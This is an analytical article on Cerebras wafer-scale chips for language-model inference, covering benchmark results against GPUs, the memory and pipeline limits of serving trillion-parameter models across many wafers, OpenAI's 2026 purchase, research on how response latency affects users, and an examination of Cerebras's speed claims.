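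Messages between cores still took a lot of time after all this work. WaferLLM multiplied one token's numbers by a matrix of about a billion weights in 2 microseconds, whereas reading the weights at full bandwidth would take about 0.1 microseconds. Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, took 1,231 microseconds. The wafer was 606 times faster, but it has about 7,000 times the bandwidth. The WaferLLM paper attributes the shortfall to long-distance messages, underused cores at the edges, and cores that can't fully overlap reading with calculating.

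### WaferLLM's results against GPUs

He and colleagues tested complete models on a WSE-2 because they had no access to a WSE-3. Llama 3 8B reached 2,700 tokens per second and Llama 2 13B about 2,040, both on regions of 420 by 420 cores. Enlarging the regions to 660 by 660, with two and a half times as many cores, slowed Llama 3 8B to 2,243 tokens per second. Prefill did benefit from more cores, because it has enough arithmetic to use them.

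They also adapted two existing compilers to the wafer as baselines. T10, designed for chips on which every core can reach every other equally fast, reached 418 tokens per second with Llama 3 8B. Ladder, which treats the memory as one shared pool, as on a GPU, reached 15. All three tests used the same chip and model, so software that doesn't account for the distances between cores on the mesh can lose over 99% of the speed.

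The larger test models, CodeLlama 34B and Qwen2 72B, don't fit in the WSE-2's 40 GB of memory, so the team ran some of their layers and scaled up the times to estimate speeds of 1,451 and 840 tokens per second for the full models. This is reasonable because the layers are nearly identical, but it leaves out the traffic between wafers. Qwen2 72B would need at least four wafers, and four hops of 5 microseconds would add only about 2% to its time per token.

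An early version of the paper reported that the wafer was 39 times faster than a single A100, which was a weak baseline because anyone who wants speed from GPUs uses several. The published version reports a speed-up of 10 to 20 times over clusters of A100s. TSMC makes both the wafer and the A100 on its 7-nanometer process. The table shows results from He and colleagues' conference slides for Llama 3 8B with 4,096 input tokens and 4,096 output tokens.

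| | 1 A100 | 8 A100s | 16 A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU output speed (tokens/s) | 78 | 260 | 164 |
| WSE-2 output speed (tokens/s) | 2,700 | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Speed advantage of the wafer | 35× | 10× | 16× |
| GPU energy per token, relative to the wafer | 0.92 | 2.22 | 7.02 |

Eight GPUs were only 3.3 times as fast as one, and 16 were slower than eight because they had to communicate between two servers. Lie cites similar measurements by the software company Databricks, in which going from two H100s to eight made a 70-billion-parameter Llama only 1.7 times faster.

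The energy figures are a poor guide to commercial services, because all these tests served one request at a time. A GPU operator would batch many requests and spread the energy over them. The tests also left much of the wafer idle. Its cores are too small to hold all the layers in one region, so He and colleagues had to split the layers among several regions, and a single request keeps only one region busy at a time. They estimate that this cuts the use of the chip fivefold, and that cores with more memory and arithmetic capacity could allow over 10,000 tokens per second.

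### Fitting 3 trillion parameters into 44 GB pieces

At 16 bits per weight, the 44 GB on a WSE-3 holds 22 billion parameters, with no space left for the KV cache. At 4 bits it holds 88 billion. Leading open models are much larger. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion parameters, which take up 500 GB at 4 bits and need at least 12 wafers. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* reports that Cerebras uses about 20 CS-3s to run the model. Cerebras says this cluster generates close to 1,000 tokens per second with speculative decoding.

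In *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras*, Chieng (2026) calculates the memory needed for Kimi K3, an open model three times as large. Three trillion parameters at 4 bits (half a byte) each take up 1.5 TB. The model has 93 layers, so each needs about 16 GB.

The number of layers that fit on a wafer depends on how they handle earlier tokens. Full attention, used in 24 of the layers, uses every earlier token in the conversation and needs a KV cache that grows with each one. Each of these layers gets its own wafer to leave enough memory for the cache. The other 69 layers use linear attention, which keeps a small summary of fixed size however long the conversation gets. Two of these layers fit on one wafer, taking up 32 GB together, so the 69 layers need 35 wafers. With the 24 for full attention, the model needs 59 wafers.

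Rounding the numbers in the example does not change the count. AMD lists 2.78 trillion parameters for K3, or 14.9 GB per layer. Three layers would then need 44.8 GB, slightly more than fits on a wafer.

The order of the layers matters more, because in K3 three linear-attention layers usually come before each full-attention layer. Two of the three can share a wafer, but under Chieng's rules the third needs its own, which would raise the total to 70 wafers. Cerebras could stay at 59 by pairing the leftover layers from different parts of the model, but tokens would then pass through some wafers twice. Either way, a token would make about 70 hops between wafers instead of 59.

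### What the hops cost

The weights stay on their wafers, and only activations cross from one wafer to the next. Between layers, K3 represents each token as 7,168 numbers, or about 14 KB at 16 bits per number. The weights of one layer are about a million times larger. Even the WSE-3's 150-gigabyte-per-second links can carry 14 KB in a tenth of a microsecond, so the delay of each hop matters much more than its bandwidth.

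Chieng gives a delay of roughly 2 microseconds per hop, which matches the direct links of the new CS-4. A service that generates 1,000 tokens per second has 1 millisecond for each token, if each pass through the model produces one token. The table shows how much of that time 59 hops would take, including the hop from the last wafer back to the first.

| Connection | Delay per hop | 59 hops | Share of 1 ms |
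|---|---|---|---|
| CS-3 | 5 µs | 295 µs | 30% |
| CS-4 through switches | 3 µs | 177 µs | 18% |
| CS-4 direct links | 2 µs | 118 µs | 12% |

With direct links, 882 microseconds remain for the 93 layers, or about 9.5 microseconds each. At 2,000 tokens per second, the same hops would take up nearly a quarter of the time per token. This is manageable, but the delay grows with every wafer, and faster chips can't reduce it. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama on only four wafers, Lie put the effect of the hops at under 1%.

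### Keeping the pipeline full

If the system generated tokens for a single user, only one of the 59 wafers would be working at any moment. Cerebras therefore runs the wafers as a pipeline. While the third wafer works on one user's token, the second works on another user's and the first on a third user's. Each user still gets tokens at nearly full speed, because the other users' tokens are processed on wafers that would otherwise be idle. During prefill, one user's prompt can fill the pipeline, because all of its tokens are known in advance and can follow each other through the wafers.

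K3 needs at least 59 simultaneous requests to keep every wafer busy. If each request gets 1,000 tokens per second, the cluster produces 59,000 tokens per second. In practice, Chieng writes, Cerebras divides the model into many more stages than there are wafers, so it needs more than 59 requests.

A stage can also process a small group of requests together (a micro-batch). Larger micro-batches raise total output but make each user wait longer. On a GPU, the first few extra requests add little time because most of the arithmetic circuits are otherwise idle. The WSE-3 has much less spare arithmetic capacity. Xie and colleagues calculate that it can do 0.74 operations for every byte it reads, while a single request with 16-bit weights already needs about one per byte. The arithmetic for a micro-batch of eight therefore takes about eight times as long as for one request, and batching saves time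 mainly by sharing message delays among the requests.

Xie and colleagues object that running the wafer this way defeats its purpose of running very fast with small batches. The criticism seems only partly right. A full pipeline doesn't slow each user down as a large GPU batch does, but it needs a separate KV cache for every request in it, and memory is the wafer's scarcest resource.

### How many users fit

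On a wafer with one full-attention layer, 16 GB of weights leave about 28 GB for the KV cache, minus whatever space the program itself needs. Every active request needs room on all 24 of these wafers, because each wafer stores the cache for its own layer. They all fill up together, and the limit is:

simultaneous requests ≤ 28 GB ÷ (tokens per request × cache bytes per token in one layer)

Chieng assumes an average request of 256,000 tokens and a cache that stores 8-bit numbers. If each token takes up 600 bytes per layer, an illustrative figure for a compressed cache, one request would need 154 MB on each full-attention wafer. About 180 requests would then fit, or three for each of the 59 wafers. At a million tokens per request, the longest K3 accepts, only 46 would fit. That is less than one per wafer, so some wafers would always be idle.

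Cerebras can move the caches of inactive conversations off the wafer to a separate server, which comes with each CS-3 and has 6 TB of ordinary memory for this. Xie and colleagues estimate that moving a cache takes several milliseconds, long enough to generate several tokens at 1,000 tokens per second. The system could move a cache between a user's messages, but doing so for every token would be far too slow.

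Long requests are common in programming. Xie and colleagues collected about 432,000 requests from coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex and found a median length of 96,300 tokens. Almost half exceeded 128,000 tokens, the most that Cerebras's public service accepted in May 2026. Cerebras had planned for an average of 64,000 tokens. Xie and colleagues attribute that figure to the limit, since users can't send longer requests. Cerebras now seems to expect much longer requests, because Chieng's example, published in October, uses 256,000 tokens.

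### Narrow links

The WSE-3's links to other machines carry only about 0.17 gigabytes per second per millimeter of the wafer's edge. Nvidia fits 130 times as much bandwidth into the same length. Xie and colleagues trace this to the way TSMC prints the wafer. All 84 dies have to be identical for their wiring to meet, so Cerebras would have to put network circuits on every die, not just the outer ones. The circuits on the inner dies would take up space and interrupt the mesh without connecting to anything.

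Cerebras says language models don't need more bandwidth than the links provide. Lie puts the traffic for the 70-billion-parameter Llama at 100 gigabits per second, less than a tenth of what the links can carry. Cerebras is developing a second wafer with optical connections, to be bonded to the first, but says this is for scientific computing.

The answer is convincing for activations, which are tiny, but the links also limit how Cerebras can divide a model. If two wafers shared every layer, they would have to exchange partial sums within each layer. With the four exchanges per layer that Erdil counts for GPUs, K3 would need 372 exchanges per token. At 2 microseconds each, these would take 744 microseconds, most of the millisecond, even if the data itself took no time to send. A pipeline is therefore the only practical choice. GPU operators can speed up a single request, up to a point, by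 using more chips for the same layer, but Cerebras can't do this with more wafers.

Mixture-of-experts models add another constraint because a token may need any of a layer's experts. Cerebras keeps all of a layer's experts on one wafer so that this traffic stays on the mesh. In August 2026, Xie and colleagues wrote that no model had yet required Cerebras to split an expert between wafers, not even GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI runs on Cerebras wafers.

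### Many wafers for each model

Xie and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, needs at least about 20 wafers at a context of a million tokens, and about 40 to serve 256 requests at once. The 40-wafer cluster would draw about a megawatt. One rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 GPUs has 20 TB of HBM, as much memory as about 450 wafers.

Chieng calls it a misconception that most of the wafers in such a cluster are idle, because the pipeline keeps them all working. That requires enough people to use the same model at the same time. A company with ten users would still need all 59 wafers to run Kimi K3, and most of them would be idle. OpenAI can keep its wafers busy more easily than most customers because it has an enormous number of users and relatively few models.

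### SRAM has stopped shrinking

New manufacturing processes used to solve this kind of problem by fitting more memory into the same area, but the WSE-3 has only 4 GB more than the WSE-2. Xie and colleagues don't expect newer processes to add more memory, because SRAM cells in TSMC's most common 3-nanometer process are no smaller than at 5 nanometers. According to Gear Live, Cerebras said at Hot Chips in August 2026 that logic and memory already use the whole area of the wafer, so more SRAM would mean fewer cores.

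Smaller models of the same quality would need fewer wafers, and so would models that store each weight in fewer bits. The 70-billion-parameter Llama that filled four wafers in 2024 would take up 35 GB at 4 bits per weight and fit on one. DeepSeek and others have also found ways to compress the KV cache, which Xie and colleagues think could make the wafer attractive even for models above a trillion parameters. But these changes help GPUs too, and developers may use the freed memory to build larger models.

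Cerebras is also working with AMD and Amazon to leave part of the work to machines with HBM. In the simplest arrangement, those machines do the prefill. This makes sense because the wafer is a poor fit for prefill. The early version of WaferLLM reports that the WSE-2 did large multiplications of the kind used in prefill about eight times faster than an A100 but used more than three times the energy.

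Handing over prefill doesn't free the memory that active conversations need during decode. Freeing it would require the HBM machines to keep the KV cache and do the attention step, while the wafers hold the rest of each layer. Each token would then leave the wafers and come back at every full-attention layer. For K3 that means 48 extra crossings per token, or 144 microseconds at 3 microseconds each, and a model with full attention in every layer would need far more. Xie and colleagues also point out that the operator of a mixed system fixes the ratio of the two kinds of machine when buying them, but the balance between prefill and decode keeps changing with how people use the models.

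## January 2026: OpenAI's reasons for buying low latency

OpenAI was already serving its users from GPUs when it decided to add Cerebras chips. In its announcement of 14 January 2026, OpenAI described a loop in which the user sends a request, the model thinks, and it sends something back. This loop runs whenever a user asks a hard question, generates code or starts an agent, which is a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser. OpenAI wanted faster replies because, it wrote, when the model replies in real time, people "do more with it, stay longer, and run higher-value workloads."

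Sachin Katti, an infrastructure executive at OpenAI, said the company wanted a mix of computing systems, each matched to the work it suits, with Cerebras as the dedicated low-latency part. OpenAI would keep its GPUs, move some work to the wafers and add more workloads in phases. It didn't say which workloads would move first. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the deal would help speed up ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026).

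Cerebras named more specific uses, including coding agents and voice chat. It also argued that speed drives the adoption of every technology, as when personal computers went from kilohertz to gigahertz and homes from dial-up to broadband. The analogy only partly works, because broadband made it practical to watch video at home, whereas a faster chip gives the same answer sooner. The nearest equivalent to home video is that a model can think for longer in the time a user is willing to wait.

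Neither company published any data on users with its announcement.

### Contacts since 2017

Cerebras wrote that the two teams had met often since 2017 to share research and early work. They also discussed a merger in 2017. Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI considered teaming up with Tesla to buy big chip company Cerebras* quotes emails released in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In the emails, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, put merger terms with Cerebras on an agenda. He told Musk and Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, that a purchase would probably go through Tesla, Musk's car company. It is unclear how far the talks got.

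In 2017, OpenAI had a different reason for wanting Cerebras's planned chips. Glitchwire's *What OpenAI Saw in Cerebras* reports that Brockman, testifying in the Musk trial, described them as the computing power OpenAI thought it was going to need. In a 2017 email, he wrote that exclusive access to the chips would give OpenAI an overwhelming hardware advantage over Google. ChatGPT launched five years later, so OpenAI did not yet have chatbot users waiting for replies.

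Altman also invested his own money in Cerebras, as The Decoder's *OpenAI signs $10 billion deal with Cerebras Systems* notes. He could therefore gain personally from the deal, which is a good reason to check the companies' account against other evidence.

The companies' latest contact before the deal involved gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They said it ran 15 times faster on Cerebras wafers than on "conventional hardware," according to a Bloomberg story in The Edge Singapore. OpenAI could see how one of its own models behaved on a wafer before sharing any private ones. Negotiations began in autumn 2025, and the companies signed a term sheet by Thanksgiving, according to *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras to Secure AI Computing Power*.

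### Longer thinking and repeated steps

Reasoning models had made slow output a bigger problem by 2026. If a model writes 10,000 hidden tokens before its answer, the user waits 200 seconds at 50 tokens per second and about 13 seconds at 750. A single B200 can reach about 50 tokens per second with a 70-billion-parameter model, and 750 is 15 times that, the largest speedup Cerebras advertised.

OpenAI had already run into the problem of slow answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that OpenAI removed a router that had automatically sent some questions to slower reasoning models. Users on the free and $5 plans now got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest model in its series, by default. The strongest reasoning models often took several minutes, and OpenAI had added an "Answer now" button that cut the thinking short. Instant was also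 the cheapest model in the series, so OpenAI may have wanted to save money as well as satisfy impatient users. But a chip that finishes the same thinking in a fifteenth of the time would reduce the need to trade quality for speed.

Thinking causes only part of the delay, though. *Watching AI Think* (2026) reports abandoning a plan to use GPT-5 in a chatbot experiment because the model responded too slowly for a flowing conversation, even at the "minimal" reasoning setting. With so little thinking, much of the wait was probably for the first token, and faster decode does little to shorten that wait.

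Agents go through the loop many times. A coding agent reads a file, changes it, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again. It can't write the second correction until it has seen the result of the first, so the waits add up.

### Four tasks at two speeds

The benefit of faster decode depends on what else the user is waiting for. The table compares the 10,000 hidden tokens with three other tasks, assuming that each request in those tasks takes one second to produce its first token.

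For the voice reply, the model generates 300 thinking tokens and then a first sentence of 15 tokens, which the speech software starts reading aloud once it is complete. The coding agent takes 20 steps, and in each one it writes 1,000 tokens and runs tools for three seconds. The chat answer is 200 tokens, or about 150 words, with no hidden thinking. A person reading 240 words per minute needs about 38 seconds to read it.

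| What the user waits for | At 50 tokens/s | At 750 tokens/s | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 10,000 hidden tokens | 200 s | 13 s | 15× |
| Start of the spoken reply | 7.3 s | 1.4 s | 5× |
| End of the agent's 20 steps | 480 s | 107 s | 4.5× |
| Reader reaches the end of the chat answer | 38.5 s | 38.5 s | none |

The agent saves the most time, over six minutes. At the lower speed, it spends 400 of its 480 seconds writing tokens, which the higher speed cuts to 27. The other 80 seconds go to tools and to waiting for first tokens, so an even faster chip would save at most another 27 seconds. The saving matters only if somebody is waiting, so a programmer who starts an agent before lunch gains nothing from it.

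A voice assistant needs the speed only when it generates hidden reasoning tokens before speaking. Without the 300 hidden tokens, it would start after 1.3 seconds at the lower speed and 1.0 at the higher. Speech at 150 words per minute then uses only three or four tokens per second, which any GPU service can supply. However, voice assistants have started to do more reasoning. Since September 2026, ChatGPT Voice has been able to use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for harder questions, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT kiadási megjegyzések* (2026), the Hungarian edition of its release notes.

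Faster inference adds almost nothing to the short chat answer because the text already arrives about nine times faster than the user reads. At 50 tokens per second, the last word appears after five seconds, by which time the user has read about 16 words. People who skim or only want to copy a block of code would notice the higher speed.

### Small delays in web search

OpenAI claims that people do more when replies are fast. Search companies tested a similar claim years ago by slowing down their own pages. Brutlag (2009), in *Speed Matters for Google Web Search*, reported experiments in which Google delayed results for one group of users and compared them with a control group. A 100-millisecond delay over four weeks cut daily searches per user by 0.20%, and a 400-millisecond delay over six weeks cut them by 0.59%.

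The effect grew over time. Users with the 400-millisecond delay made 0.44% fewer searches in the first three weeks and 0.74% fewer in the next three. In the five weeks after Google removed the delay, they still made 0.21% fewer searches than the control group. People seem to form habits around a service's speed, which supports OpenAI's argument better than the size of the effect does.

Microsoft found a similar effect on its search engine Bing, where a longer delay of two seconds reduced queries per user by 1.8% and revenue per user by 4.3%, according to Hamilton (2009), in *The Cost of Latency*. Hamilton also repeats a claim by Marissa Mayer, then at Google, that half a second of delay had reduced traffic by 20%, but Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters*, doubt that the delay explains much of the drop. Google had tripled the number of results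 on the page in that test, and the delay was a side effect. Bing's own slowdown tests suggest that half a second of delay reduces revenue by about 3%.

The same paper describes a test in which Bing delayed only the right-hand part of the page by 250 milliseconds. Microsoft could detect no effect on its main measures, even with almost 20 million users in the experiment. Users were presumably looking at the results on the left. A long chatbot answer is similar, because a reader on the first line doesn't need the tenth line yet.

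It is hard to estimate how much latency matters for ChatGPT from the search engine findings. They concern delays of fractions of a second on a page that people use many times a day, while a reasoning model can take minutes to answer. Search engines also earn more advertising revenue when people search more, whereas extra questions from a ChatGPT subscriber on a flat monthly fee raise OpenAI's costs and increase its revenue only if the subscriber stays longer or moves to a more expensive plan.

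### Waiting for a language model

Designers have long used three approximate limits for computer response times. A response within 0.1 seconds feels instantaneous, one within a second doesn't interrupt the user's train of thought, and after about 10 seconds the user's attention drifts. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) review this research in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* and doubt that it carries over directly to chatbots. By these limits, even the 13 seconds of thinking at 750 tokens per second would be slightly too long. The voice reply benefits more clearly, since its delay falls from 7.3 seconds to not much over one.

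Tan and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 240 people used a chatbot based on GPT-4o for three writing or advice tasks. People waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first word, depending on their group, and the rest followed at 25 tokens per second. The delay had no significant effect on how many prompts people sent. People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers less thoughtful (5.76 on a seven-point scale) than those who waited 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11), the opposite of what OpenAI's argument would suggest. Of the 140 who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, and 7% described it as frustrating or disruptive.

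This doesn't show that people will put up with slow chatbots. The participants were paid to finish their tasks, so they had a reason to keep prompting however long it took. They also used the system for only about half an hour, while Google's users reacted more strongly after several weeks.

People talking to a virtual character were less patient. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) compared delays of 1.5, 4 and 6.5 seconds. Longer delays made the characters seem less competent and made people less engaged and less willing to talk to the characters again. Of 54 participants, 31 preferred the character with the shortest delay and 33 disliked the one with the longest. These delays cover almost the same range as the voice example in the table, so the results fairly directly support using fast chips for voice.

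The best evidence on ordinary chatbot use comes from *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), which analyzed 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous models' answers to their question and are free to leave. Slow answers are often long answers to hard questions, so simply comparing fast and slow answers would mix the effect of waiting with the effect of content. Chen and colleagues therefore measured how slow each answer was relative to what was normal for its model and length. As a further check, they used days when a model was running slowly for other visitors too, because those slowdowns have little to do with what a particular visitor asked.

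Doubling the wait lowered the chance of a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from an average of 23%. If that held over a 15-fold speed-up, the share of visitors who ask again would rise to about 28%. But across the fastest 80% of conversations, where typical waits ranged from 10 to 40 seconds, that share varied by less than half a point. In the slowest tenth, where the typical wait was 111 seconds, visitors were 3.6 points less likely to ask again than in the fastest tenth. This suggests that a faster chip helps most with answers that take a minute or more, as those from reasoning models tend to.

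In WildChat, a collection of conversations from a free website that gave access to ChatGPT, Chen and colleagues again found that slower replies made people less likely to write another message. The median wait across the 4.4 million replies was 6 seconds. This time, most of the drop came between the fastest tenth of replies and the next tenth, so small delays seemed to matter too. But for GPT-4-class and newer models, the estimate based on busy hours was indistinguishable from zero.

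Both data sets count further messages, which are an imperfect sign of satisfaction because a user may stop when the first answer was good enough. Neither covers professional programmers using coding agents, for whom OpenAI's case for low latency is probably strongest.

Chen and colleagues also found that an answer can arrive too fast. To save money, compar:IA sometimes reused a stored answer, which appeared in full in a median of 0.3 seconds, instead of generating a new one. The same text won 57% of the votes that picked a winner when it appeared gradually, but only 29% when it appeared all at once, and voters then more often called it superficial or incorrect. The penalty was larger when the other model was still writing its answer, but stored answers got fewer thumbs-up even when both answers appeared all at once.

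At 750 tokens per second, the chip would generate the 200-token chat answer in 0.27 seconds, about as long as those stored answers took to appear. OpenAI could display the text more slowly than the chip generates it, but then users would see little of the speed OpenAI had paid for.

### Reported dissatisfaction with GPUs

Three weeks after the announcement, Reuters' *OpenAI is unsatisfied with some Nvidia chips and looking for alternatives* (2026) gave a blunter account of OpenAI's reasons. Eight people familiar with the matter said OpenAI had been looking since 2025 for alternatives to some of Nvidia's newest chips. Seven of them said the chips were too slow at producing answers for certain kinds of work, such as software development and AI systems that communicate with other software. OpenAI's search focused on chips with a lot of SRAM.

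One source said OpenAI needed new hardware for about 10% of its future inference computing. This is one person's forecast, but it fits Katti's description of Cerebras as one specialized part of a larger portfolio.

Another source said the problem was especially visible in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and that staff blamed some of its weakness on Nvidia's GPUs. Codex competes with Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which both make more use of Google's AI chips. A team whose product is behind has an incentive to blame hardware, and Reuters gave no measurements to support the claim. But Altman made a similar point on the record in a call with reporters on 30 January, saying that coding customers would "put a big premium on speed" and that the Cerebras deal was one way to meet this demand. He added that speed was less important for casual ChatGPT users.

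Altman's case is narrower than the one OpenAI and Cerebras had made two weeks earlier, when Katti spoke of bringing real-time AI "to many more people" and Cerebras spoke of reaching hundreds of millions of users. Altman's case also fits better with the studies of waiting and the arithmetic for a short chat answer.

OpenAI and Nvidia played down the dispute. Nvidia said customers keep choosing it for inference because it offers the best performance and total cost at scale. OpenAI said it relied on Nvidia for the vast majority of its inference and that Nvidia delivered the best performance per dollar. Altman wrote on X that Nvidia makes the best AI chips in the world and that he hoped OpenAI would be a "gigantic customer" for a very long time (Gallagher, 2026, *OpenAI's Altman Says Nvidia Makes the Best AI Chips in the World*).

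None of these replies contradicts the complaint about speed. Processing requests in large batches lowers the cost of running GPUs but slows each response, so OpenAI can call Nvidia the best value and still want something faster for programmers. Both companies also had reason to be polite, because they were still negotiating an investment in OpenAI that Nvidia had said could reach $100 billion.

OpenAI had also talked to Groq, another maker of SRAM-based chips. Reuters reports that the talks ended when Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025. OpenAI had already signed its term sheet with Cerebras by then, so it did not choose Cerebras only because it had lost Groq. Nvidia had also approached Cerebras about an acquisition, but Cerebras turned it down.

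### More capacity and a supplier besides Nvidia

OpenAI was also short of computing power in general. Katti said that available compute was the biggest predictor of the company's revenue, and *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras to Secure AI Computing Power* describes a severe capacity shortage. The Decoder puts OpenAI's count of weekly users at well over 900 million. Another 750 megawatts would help even if the chips were no faster than GPUs.

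However, the need for capacity alone is a poor explanation for choosing wafers. Nvidia's researchers found wafers poor value for users who accept low speeds, and OpenAI says it gets the most performance per dollar from Nvidia. A company that only wanted more tokens would do better to buy more GPUs, if it could get them. The shortage may still have made OpenAI more willing to sign with a small supplier whose chips don't depend on scarce HBM.

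Press reports say OpenAI wanted to rely less on Nvidia, though OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention this. Gardizy and Pau's *OpenAI to Spend More Than $20 Billion on Cerebras Chips* reports that OpenAI struck the deal for this reason and potentially to lower its computing expenses. OpenAI had already ordered GPUs from AMD, a second supplier for ordinary inference. Cerebras adds a supplier for fast inference, and having more suppliers lets OpenAI bargain harder with each of them.

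Saving money is a less plausible motive because OpenAI has praised Nvidia's value for money. The wafers could still reduce OpenAI's total bill if the shares it receives from Cerebras offset enough of the price, or if the competition leads Nvidia to charge less for the GPUs that handle most of OpenAI's computing.

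## What the claim of up to 15 times faster measures

In January 2026, Cerebras wrote that language models on its machines "deliver responses up to 15× faster than GPU-based systems." It didn't name a model, a GPU or a competing provider. In a footnote, it said that the comparisons came from outside benchmarks or its own tests, and that results may vary with the workload, configuration, date and model. Its prospectus in May was slightly more precise, comparing Cerebras with "leading GPU-based solutions" on leading open-source models. In August, Cerebras advertised the CS-4 as up to 30 times faster than GPU systems.

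"Up to" lets the company choose which competitor to compare itself with. Artificial Analysis listed 20 providers of the same open model that month, and Cerebras was 56 times faster than the slowest of them. The word "responses" is also imprecise, because the benchmarks behind the claim measure output speed, which excludes the wait for the first token.

### Where the 15 comes from

The number appears in a post from August 2025, when OpenAI had just released gpt-oss-120b, a model with about 120 billion parameters. Cerebras (2025) reported 3,045 tokens per second on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers, and called this 15 times faster than the leading GPU cloud, which must therefore have reached about 203 tokens per second. GPU providers had had almost no time to tune their software for the new model. By mid-September, Artificial Analysis had measured 313 tokens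 per second on one of them, according to Clarifai's *Artificial Analysis Benchmarks on GPT-OSS-120B* (2025). Cerebras's reported speed would be less than 10 times that.

The prospectus also lists 2,457 tokens per second for a 70-billion-parameter Llama on Cerebras, 15 times the 164 it lists for the fastest of the big cloud companies. But those companies don't specialize in speed. Cerebras had also stopped offering that model and the 405-billion-parameter Llama on its public cloud by then, and Xie and colleagues suspect that both cost too much to serve.

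That leaves little public evidence to check. Artificial Analysis' *Cerebras* page currently covers only gpt-oss-120b, at two reasoning-effort settings. Kimi K3 has about 25 times as many parameters as that model. The closest thing to a test on a large model is OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol, which runs roughly 14 times faster on Cerebras, according to The Next Web.

Earlier comparisons gave very different ratios. In late 2024, Cerebras reported running Llama 3.1 405B at 969 tokens per second, 12 times the best GPU result. The table lists this result alongside other tests, including two from 2026 that use data from Artificial Analysis.

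| Date | Model | Cerebras (tokens/s) | GPU system (tokens/s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Llama 3.1 70B | 450 | 86, fastest listed H100 service | 5 |
| Late 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 969 | about 81, best GPU result | 12 |
| May 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | 2,522 | 1,038, Nvidia's own B200 server | 2.4 |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | 3,045 | about 203, leading GPU cloud | 15 |
| April 2026 | gpt-oss-120b | 1,652 | 615, Fireworks | 2.7 |
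| August 2026 | gpt-oss-120b | 1,851 | 328, Databricks | 5.6 |

The ratio of 15 is the highest in the table and comes from the week in which the model was released.

### Cerebras against GPU services in 2026

The next table compares Cerebras with the fastest and the median GPU service for gpt-oss-120b. The August figures come from Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern* and the November figures from Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*. Neither page lists the hardware each provider uses. The comparison leaves out Groq and SambaNova, which make their own chips, and Google and Amazon, which might be running the model on chips of their own. It treats the remaining providers as GPU services, 12 in August and 10 in November.

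| | Cerebras | Fastest GPU service | Median GPU service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output speed, August | 1,851 tokens/s | 328 tokens/s | 173 tokens/s |
| Time to first token, August | 0.49 s | 0.64 s | 0.95 s |
| Whole response, August | 1.8 s | 8.3 s | 15.5 s |
| Inference time per task, November | 0.9 min | 3.8 min | 7.2 min |
| Cost per task, November | $0.76 | $0.35 | $0.21 |

The fastest GPU service was Databricks in August and Microsoft's Azure in November. The $0.35 price is Azure's. The whole response has about 2,000 tokens of thinking and a 500-token answer.

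Cerebras generated output 5.6 times as fast as the fastest GPU service and almost 11 times as fast as the median. Its lead fell to 4.5 and 8.4 times for the whole response, because it was only slightly quicker to produce the first token. Baseten, one of the GPU services, took 0.26 seconds to do so. The task times in November show a similar lead, but they count only inference time, so an agent that also has to run tests would gain less.

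Cerebras charged about twice as much per task as Azure and finished in about a quarter of the time. That seems a fair price when someone is waiting for the result, but it is a bad deal for work that can run overnight, since CoreWeave did the same task for 7 cents.

The claim also compares Cerebras only with GPUs. Cerebras was 2.6 times faster than its closest competitor of any kind, SambaNova, whose service reached 710 tokens per second in August.

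### One Cerebras speed, two ratios

Fireworks, a company that serves open models on GPUs, shows how much depends on the other side of the comparison. Artificial Analysis measured its gpt-oss-120b service at 615 tokens per second in April, according to Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120B (low) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, and at 125 in August. Against Cerebras's August speed, the two results give:

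1,851 ÷ 615 = 3.0

1,851 ÷ 125 = 14.8

Both lines have the same provider and model. The April test used the low thinking setting and the August test the high one, but the setting mainly changes how many tokens the model writes and should have little effect on how fast it writes them. Artificial Analysis doesn't explain the drop. GPUs rarely get slower by themselves, so Fireworks probably changed how it runs the model, for instance by putting more users in each batch.

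Batch size alone can change the ratio this much. SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on MI355X* reports tests of the model on an AMD GPU at several speeds per user. At 50 tokens per second per user, the GPU processed 38,497 tokens per second in total, at a cost of 1.1 cents per million. At 200 per user, the total fell to 8,871 and the cost rose to 4.7 cents. Cerebras would be 37 times faster than this GPU at the first setting and 9 times faster at the second. An operator that sells cheap tokens will choose a setting near the first and look very slow in a speed test.

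### Speculative decoding and the Maverick test

Cerebras's narrowest lead in the first table came from a test in which Nvidia was aiming for speed. In May 2025, Artificial Analysis measured Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, at 1,038 tokens per second for a single user on a server with eight Blackwell GPUs. A week later it measured 2,522 tokens per second on Cerebras, as Cerebras (2025) announced. Cerebras was 2.4 times as fast, which is a large lead but much smaller than 15 times.

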